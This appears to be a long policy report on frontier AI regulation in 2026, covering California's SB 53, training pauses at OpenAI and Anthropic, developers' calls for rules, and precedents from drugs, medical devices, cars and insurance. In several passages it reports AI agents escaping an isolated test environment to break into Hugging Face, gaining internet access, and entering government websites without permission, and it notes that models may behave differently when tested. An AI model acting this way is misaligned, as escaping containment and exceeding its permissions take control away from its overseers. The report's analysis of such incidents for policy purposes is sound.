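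OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the report it published with the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

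In this dispute, an outside group could compare the framework with the model report only because both were public. But if a company can decide what an unclear promise means in the same document that announces the release, the promise does little to constrain the company beforehand.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company has admitted that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet.

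The complaint's first page lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws as the legal grounds, not SB 53. The suit is therefore weak evidence that the state can enforce SB 53 effectively, although a breach of another law can support a claim under the unfair competition law. The older laws may suit the state better because it wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger as well as pay penalties.

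Published promises could still matter in a case like this because they give the state statements to disprove, such as a company's claim that it tests its models under strict control. A disclosure law produces more such statements. The investigation also suggests that the state learns little without compulsion. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

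### Disclosure as a way to gather evidence

The strongest defence of SB 53 holds even if the law hasn't yet made any model safer. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the law helps with the evidence dilemma. Companies know most about their systems, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose their reasons. Government bodies then check what the companies say, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

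The report discloses that several of the people involved joined organisations with a stake in the subject after they had done the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the survey of managers, is now at Anthropic. Another writer is at the Office of Emergency Services, which administers part of the law, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Cuéllar is also partly judging his own idea, because he co-led the 2025 state report that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach.

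Some people who are wary of regulation also support the approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. He considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI also published Rinehart's case for waiting to legislate.

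So far, though, California has trusted developers much more than it has checked on them. It requires no outside audits, and its reporting duty missed the most important incident of the law's first year. *Trust but Verify* accepts that the state needs stronger ways to test companies' claims and fuller reports of serious incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more wouldn't be enough, because many of the details must stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes independent auditors who can see private information and publish their conclusions. Illinois will be the first state to try something similar, but not until 2028.

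Some fixes would take little effort. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a loosened promise for the original one. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected or alarming model behaviour before anyone is hurt, even when the model hasn't been released. They also warn against requiring companies to report risk assessments without requiring them to do the assessments properly, since a company could then avoid having anything to report by not looking for risks.

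A larger change would be to decide what counts as an adequate framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants federal minimum standards for every large developer's framework, which would be a step from requiring disclosure towards requiring a minimum level of safety. The Great American AI Act, the bill now before Congress that is closest to the state laws, mainly repeats their requirements, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. All three states have prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

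## What slowed developers in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, held back a new model and put off training another. A developer gives up much more by doing this than by publishing a framework. No government is known to have ordered these decisions. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 concerns models nearly ready for release, while most of these delays came at an earlier stage.

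| Date in 2026 | Decision | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI reports that it stopped staff from using a model built for long tasks | Unknown | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a halt to one kind of training on its newest models | Two weeks | The July break-in and the hacking skills of a coming model |
| August 18 | OpenAI keeps its largest planned training run on hold | Open-ended | It wanted more evidence that its models behave as intended |
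| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | 11 days | It wanted additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI delays a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Its researchers' security concerns |
| November 30 | Anthropic reports that it put off training its next model | At least six weeks | It wanted to protect the weights and improve the model's behaviour |

### The July incidents and the August pause

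OpenAI restricted one of its models before the public knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, the company reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited use by staff. A day later it disclosed the break-in, which had affected at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

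OpenAI's first response was to quickly stop running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each job before letting it restart. Later, for two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets a score for each attempt) on its newest models meant for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. On August 18 a significant number of jobs were still waiting for stricter security.

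OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof for security alarms onto its staff. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Governments want a similar burden of proof, on a larger scale, for releases.

### Why OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the July incident, and the other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking skills in OpenAI's safety framework. The response closely fits the first reason, since the agents in that incident had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment and OpenAI spent the following weeks rebuilding that isolation. This work suggests that OpenAI wasn't worried only about its image, because it could have announced a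 pause without doing the engineering.

But OpenAI also told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has some reason to prefer this account, because it makes the pause look like foresight, but the company's older *Preparedness Framework* supports it. The framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at that level, so the pause partly fulfilled an existing commitment.

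Keeping that promise may also have been a legal duty under SB 53. In May OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices match that law and the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers in August, the same month as OpenAI's announcement. But only the timing suggests that the threat of fines influenced the pause, since OpenAI mentioned no law when it explained its decision. California's fines are probably small compared with the cost of two weeks of lost training, though Europe's are large enough to matter.

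The effect of staff pressure is harder to judge. On July 28, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said it expected the need to slow down to come "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Three weeks later, it announced that it had already slowed down. The evidence about Astra, which had arrived in between, may explain the change better than the letter does.

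All of these pressures came within four weeks, so their order does little to show which mattered most. Anthropic is a rough comparison. It faced the same state laws and White House, and its staff signed the same letter, but the break-in was OpenAI's. Anthropic announced no such pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. This suggests the incident was the main cause, although a comparison of two companies is weak evidence.

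The August pause also had limits. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The model was on the market by September 11.

### A second pause in September

By then OpenAI was under more pressure from its own people. After resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, Sam Altman had told a staff meeting that the company might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026)). A few days later he was unusually open about a reputational motive, saying that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, but one worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*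 (2026)).

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to pause training. It was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause costs less if the idle chips can serve paying customers. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that this was its reason, but it could have made the decision easier.

On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals. The company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, so the August work on isolation had evidently not closed every route. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, for example by getting into government websites without permission. In both months,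 a costly pause followed a specific failure inside the company.

The clearest evidence that staff influenced a decision is OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of concerns its researchers had raised. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay may have resulted from an ordinary internal review rather than from employees forcing reluctant managers to act.

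AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so the delay may have been partly for his benefit. But the Wall Street Journal broke the news, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

OpenAI also began to change its rules for future training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal.

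By November 18, OpenAI had a safety system covering three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place offline, and the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These rules may matter more than the pauses because they apply to every later model. But OpenAI wrote them itself and can loosen them, as developers have often done with their frameworks.

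### Lawsuits and the federal inquiry

The lawsuits came too late to have caused the pauses. Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. California sued OpenAI four days later. OpenAI had already resumed training on October 1.

The threat of legal action may have worked earlier. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before suing. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A developer that knows investigators will read its records has a reason to act on warnings, but it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of the inquiry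 before its August pause.

OpenAI published its three-stage system two days after California sued. Moving frontier training offline takes longer than that, so the lawsuit can't be the reason for the measures, though it may have affected when and how OpenAI described them.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay is the main exception to the pattern of developers pausing after a failure. The company delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

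Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If two rivals are three months apart, six weeks is half the gap. The simple race models would not predict such a sacrifice from a company acting alone.

Outsiders can't check the figure, however, because Anthropic had not announced when training was supposed to start. Amodei also disclosed the delay in an essay arguing for legislation, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The essay's purpose and timing both gave him reason to present Anthropic as careful, although shareholders might have preferred to hear that the next model was on schedule. There is also no public record of delays that Anthropic or its rivals considered and rejected, so the known cases may make developers look more cautious than they are.

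In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes how rivalry can encourage safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and he calls this a "Race to the Top". This account of how competition for scarce researchers might work is plausible, but Amodei benefits if people believe it.

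In September Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The accord that Trump and six companies signed later that month recommended similar steps across the industry, though the White House may have got the idea from somewhere other than Anthropic.

### Developers ask for rules

While they were slowing down, both companies also asked governments to regulate them. On September 9 OpenAI urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the requests:

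- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
- compulsory monitoring for misbehaviour by models
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before deployment

The fourth item closely matches what happened in July. OpenAI made the connection itself in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, writing that its investigations of the incident show why the whole industry needs stronger standards.

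The same explanation doesn't work for Anthropic. On June 4, before the July incidents, it had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. In October it showed lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), officials would first have to determine that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

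The figures resemble those in SB 53, but the power to stop a release goes far beyond disclosure. As reported, the bill would still let a developer release a model unless officials found it dangerous, so it isn't an approval regime, and the burden of proof would stay with the government. The word "imminently" makes that burden heavier. OpenAI's proposed evaluation before deployment would put more of the burden on the developer.

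Amodei's essay of November 30 goes further than the draft bill. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government influence over the pace of development. One of the speed limits would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

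On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits would rise over time. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a developer that had to prove its safeguards at each step might wait a long time. But much depends on who judges the proof, and a judge chosen by the developers would be weak.

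The limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that they could rest partly on perplexity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely pieces of text, so a lower number means better predictions. Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate, but it is an incomplete guide to danger because reinforcement learning can make a model more persistent, or better at hacking, without improving its predictions.

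Expecting a law may have encouraged the companies to make their November proposals. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January, and their leaders support AI legislation. A company that thinks a law is coming has good reason to help write it. But both companies had begun asking before the election, so it can't explain why they started.

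### Relief from rivals or protection from them

A developer that believes it should slow down has a reason to want a law, because a law slows its rivals too. Anthropic, for example, has on its own adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for everyone. OpenAI likewise wants "government interventions that shift incentives" to accompany any agreement among developers.

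The less flattering explanation is that rules can protect large companies from small ones. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. If audits and monitoring cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.25 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 10 percent for one with sales of $500 million.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself instead of the public. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception from other readers outside Anthropic too.

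Amodei's essay offers a partial answer by calling for a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A company looking for easy protection would more likely ask Congress to override the states. Anthropic has also started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. The plan is aimed at frontier developers, not at every company that uses AI.

The accusation is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators would be hardest on a small developer trying to reach the frontier, and an exemption for small companies would help it only until it got there. But a waiting period for much stronger models would first slow the leaders, including Anthropic, and give everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic would have little reason to request that if it wanted only to keep competitors out.

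A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its proposal is good. In Laufer and colleagues' game, described earlier, well-chosen safety floors make the product safer and earn both companies more. A legislator would do better to ask whether a rule reduces risk and whether a cheaper version would work as well for small developers.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Axios reported on November 24 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought slowing down was not enough and wanted training to stop.

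OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back. Researchers' doubts about their companies' models give both developers a reason to delay that is independent of any government. This makes it harder to tell what effect an official request has, since a developer whose researchers distrust a model might hold it back anyway.

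Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but the models would still do research and write code on the developer's own computers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown.

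## Evidence from drugs, medical devices and cars

American drug companies have spent more than six decades under a safety rule they could not rewrite, while no frontier AI developer has yet spent even one decade under such a rule. Makers of cars and medical devices have faced strict standards or large lawsuits for almost as long as the drug companies. Researchers can therefore compare what companies in these industries did before and after the rules changed, or in countries with different rules.

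### The 1962 drug law

A 1938 law already required American companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the FDA didn't reject the application within a fixed time, the company could start selling the drug. Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that much of the evidence amounted to testimonials, and that companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision.

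The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the testing was inadequate. But about 20,000 American patients had received it as an experimental drug, and ten babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy were born with deformities.

In 1962 Congress made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the time limit on the FDA's reviews and gave the agency control over trials on people. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 430 pages for one new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

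The new law might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, quotes two drug researchers who thought the drug would still have reached the American market under the 1962 rules. But the ten American births resulted from research use, which the law brought under control.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out what the law cost consumers. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948–1962:

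new drugs = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already developed

The equation uses the logarithms of prescriptions and spending from about two years earlier, because developing a drug took about that long. Peltzman assumed that companies want more drugs when the market grows, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. The equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year when extended past 1962. Peltzman therefore attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

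Patients would have lost nothing if those drugs didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped over its first four years as they learned what it could do. It hardly dropped. For one year's new drugs, he estimated that patients wasted $0.4 million in the first year and gained $43 million beyond what they paid. He concluded that the law cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

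Hospital purchases fitted this conclusion. Hospitals often relied on expert committees to choose drugs, and at first they bought far fewer of the drugs introduced just before the law than other buyers did. Within four years they had doubled those drugs' share of their purchases and nearly caught up, which suggests the experts had been too cautious.

### Objections to Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman's equation is based on 15 years of data and leaves out anything besides the law that made drugs harder to develop, so it attributes the effects of those other causes to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies might already have made the easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better safety tests would have raised costs even if no law had required them.

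Grabowski and colleagues used Britain for comparison. Its companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had affected the country directly. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows their figures converted into research spending per new drug, in millions of dollars at 1963 prices.

| Period | United States | Britain |
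|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. If American costs would otherwise have risen as fast as British ones, the American law requiring proof of effectiveness roughly doubled them. After statistical adjustments, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law raised costs by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise. British costs then jumped in the 1970s, after Britain began to require proof of effectiveness too.

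The comparison with Britain is better evidence than Peltzman's equation, although the British figures cover only two years before 1962. It may understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to meet American rules. The law probably made new drugs much more expensive to develop, but it doesn't explain the whole decline.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefits has a different weakness, because it assumes that doctors learn within four years whether a drug works. Seidman points out that doctors generally can't learn much from experience without a large controlled experiment. Many patients recover no matter what they take. If doctors couldn't tell which drugs worked, demand for the useless ones would have held up too, and Peltzman's test would have missed most of the waste.

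The 1973 article also leaves out safety. An FDA official told a Senate hearing that he didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. We can still calculate how much harm the law would have to prevent to justify its cost. If preventing a death or severe disability is worth $1 million, an invented figure, the law would have to prevent 330 to 400 cases a year. At $10 million, it would have to prevent 33 to 40.

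### Harmful drugs and delayed ones

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs instead of totals. According to Seidman, he looked at the drugs sold in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence and consulted doctors in both countries. British patients had suffered somewhat more from side effects, but Wardell judged that they had gained more from getting useful drugs sooner.

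Two of the drugs in dispute were practolol and oxprenolol, heart medicines that some patients with asthma or heart failure could take when they couldn't tolerate the American alternative. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. That harm weakens the case for approving drugs quickly, and a comparison that ended in 1971 could not have included it.

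Part of the American delay came from how the FDA worked rather than from the law. The agency approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff blamed one official who distrusted whatever companies told him. The FDA then removed what it saw as bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell testified that the agency had improved markedly.

Regulators also have a personal reason to delay, because they can expect to answer for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could find no case in its history of Congress holding a hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings into its approvals were too frequent to count.

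### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

An approval regime clearly can change what companies do, and at considerable cost. But Peltzman's figures probably overstate the cost of a rule about safety alone, because American companies already had to show that their drugs were safe before 1962 and still introduced about 40 new ones a year. The 1962 law added stricter evidence, an open-ended review and proof of effectiveness, but governments are not asking AI developers to prove that their models are useful.

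Drugs are easier to test than frontier models. A drug doesn't change after its trial and treats a particular disease, so researchers can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A frontier model does thousands of different jobs, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and is soon replaced by a newer one. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. A further delay of 20 months would span several generations of AI models.

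Harm from AI could also be harder to contain than harm from a drug. Even thalidomide injured only the people who took it and their children, and withdrawing it prevented new injuries. An AI catastrophe could reach people who never used the system and continue after its developer withdrew it. That strengthens the case for checking AI systems before release, but they are also hard to test and change quickly, which weakens it.

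The drug law covered every drug sold in America, wherever the company was based, which limited the problem of foreign rivals. But American companies started to launch more of their discoveries in Britain first. An AI developer could likewise release a model abroad, and people at home might still use it over the internet or download its weights.

Drug trial controls are probably the most useful precedent because they apply before release. The American thalidomide births happened before any approval, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have covered neither.

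### When suppliers fear lawsuits

Medical devices provide evidence on liability, which penalises a company after an injury instead of checking its product beforehand. In the late 1980s, patients began to suffer serious problems with artificial jaw joints made by Vitek. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the plastic. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits.

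DuPont and other suppliers responded by withdrawing from the implant business, including for implants that had caused no trouble. Suppose a supplier earns $200,000 a year from selling plastic to implant makers and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so it does better to stop selling, even if nothing is wrong with its plastic.

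Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. They left out jaw and breast implants because a loss of confidence among patients could also have reduced patenting. They also found that implant patents by American companies fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers.

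*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), the published version of the study, reports no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for plastics. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents recovered four to five years later. The 2019 version estimates that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but it doesn't subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

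A frontier developer is in a similar position to DuPont, since it sells one general-purpose product to many industries. In Tsoy's model, described earlier, a developer that takes on more of the liability charges its customers more. But implant makers apparently could not pay enough to keep their suppliers. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen with AI, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that build on AI are small enough to go bankrupt. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical advice might refuse to serve any hospital, even a careful one.

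### How much liability is too much

The implant case is extreme. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, while very high costs were associated with less. At the average liability cost in their sample, liability raised research and development spending relative to company size by 15 percent.

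A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product, but if it expects to pay more than any version of the product could earn, it has a reason to leave the market. Viscusi gives contraceptives as an example of the second case. A 1990 report found that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing them, partly because of rising liability costs.

Viscusi and Moore compared companies in a single period, so companies with higher liability costs may have differed in other ways. Changes in state law are a better test. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports on another study by Galasso and Luo, which looked at states that limited how much patients could win in lawsuits against doctors. Medical device patents fell by 14 percent in those states, possibly because doctors who worry less about being sued are less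 eager to buy equipment that prevents accidents.

### Whether lawsuits lead to safer devices

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to ask the FDA to approve a new device of that kind. Its competitors also introduced fewer, though their decline was about half as large. Other kinds of device were unaffected, and applications recovered around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

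The companies' overall patenting did not slow, and during the lawsuits they were more likely to file patents that mentioned safety or the prevention of failures. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share than before of the problems later reported with their new devices. This suggests that liability shifts research towards safety, but neither measure is very good. The patent measure relies on keywords, and nobody knows how many patients used each device. Doctors may also have avoided giving the devices under suspicion to their sickest patients.

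Lawsuits may not improve a product quickly. Companies seemed to hold back new devices until the lawsuits ended, which took seven years on average. A redesign can look like an admission that the old version was defective, so a company may delay an improvement on its lawyers' advice.

The study is also relevant to the AI disclosure laws. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices report problems to a database that the public couldn't see, and it received 5.8 million such reports. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when the public could see them. California's summary of AI incidents will leave out the companies' names, so it may do little to help victims sue.

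Approval can also weaken liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers were exempt from many state lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and litigation over those devices declined. If an AI approval regime included a similar exemption, a developer would have less reason to keep looking for dangers after its model passed.

Liability should work best for AI harms that resemble device injuries, where a known victim can show what a particular product did. It is much less useful when nobody can trace the harm or when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. It is also slow. No general-purpose chatbot was in wide use seven years ago, in 2019, so a lawsuit of average length could end long after people had stopped using the model. Foreign rivals are a smaller concern if victims can sue every company that sells in the country, but they may have nobody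 to sue over a model that an anonymous user downloaded and altered.

### Selling safety and requiring it

Ford's 1956 safety campaign was an early test of whether customers would reward a careful company. It promoted safety features under the name Lifeguard, including the $9 seat belts mentioned earlier, and Robert McNamara, a senior executive, supported it. According to Arbel, Henry Ford II scaled it back and reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars".

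Volvo did better with its three-point belt. It let competitors copy the design and became famous for safety. But drivers could still buy another make without belts. From 1968, US federal law required belts in all new passenger cars, so a manufacturer that fitted them no longer risked losing customers to a cheaper car without them.

Deaths per mile driven fell by more than a third between the mid-1960s and 1980. Roads, speed limits and emergency care changed over the same years, so the standards can't account for the whole drop. And many drivers didn't wear their seat belts until states began to require it in the 1980s.

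Researchers disagreed more sharply about how drivers respond to safer cars. In 1975 Peltzman argued that they drive more dangerously, and that this had cancelled out the lives saved by the federal standards and shifted some of the deaths to pedestrians. Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect.

Suppose 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die in crashes each year, and seat belts halve the risk of dying for people in cars that crash. If drivers then crash 20 percent more often, 48 people in cars and 24 pedestrians die. Total deaths fall from 100 to 72, although more pedestrians die. In this example, total deaths would rise only if crashes increased by more than two-thirds.

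AI users could behave in the same way. Someone who hears that a model has passed a safety test may check its answers less carefully or give it access to a bank account. A developer may also treat a better safeguard as a reason to release a more capable model. A regulator should therefore measure real-world accidents as well as test scores.

The competitive problem carries over well to AI. Ford's experience fits the race models, in which a developer that acts alone loses out, and a standard that applies to everyone selling in a market removes much of that disadvantage. Testing carries over less well, because engineers can crash a car into a wall and see what happens to a dummy, but no comparable test exists for losing control of an AI system. Car safety could also improve through trial and error, since each crash harmed only a few people. Nine years passed between Volvo's decision and the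 federal requirement, and AI regulators have far less time than that.

### Insurance as a private regulator

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes their methods. They can charge careful customers less, inspect them, refuse to cover those who ignore a safety code and make customers bear part of each loss. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay, works against these efforts. Insurance reduces accidents only when the insurer's efforts outweigh that tendency.

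Suppose a company has $200 million in assets and a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A precaution costing $15 million would halve that chance and save society $25 million on average. The table, in millions of dollars, shows whether the company would take the precaution.

| Arrangement | Company's expected cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving, before the $15 million |
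|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can see the precaution | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can't see it | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Without insurance, the company can lose only what it owns, so the precaution isn't worth the money. Insurance makes the precaution worthwhile if the insurer can recognise it, but otherwise leaves the company with even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. The company also wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because it would pay $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

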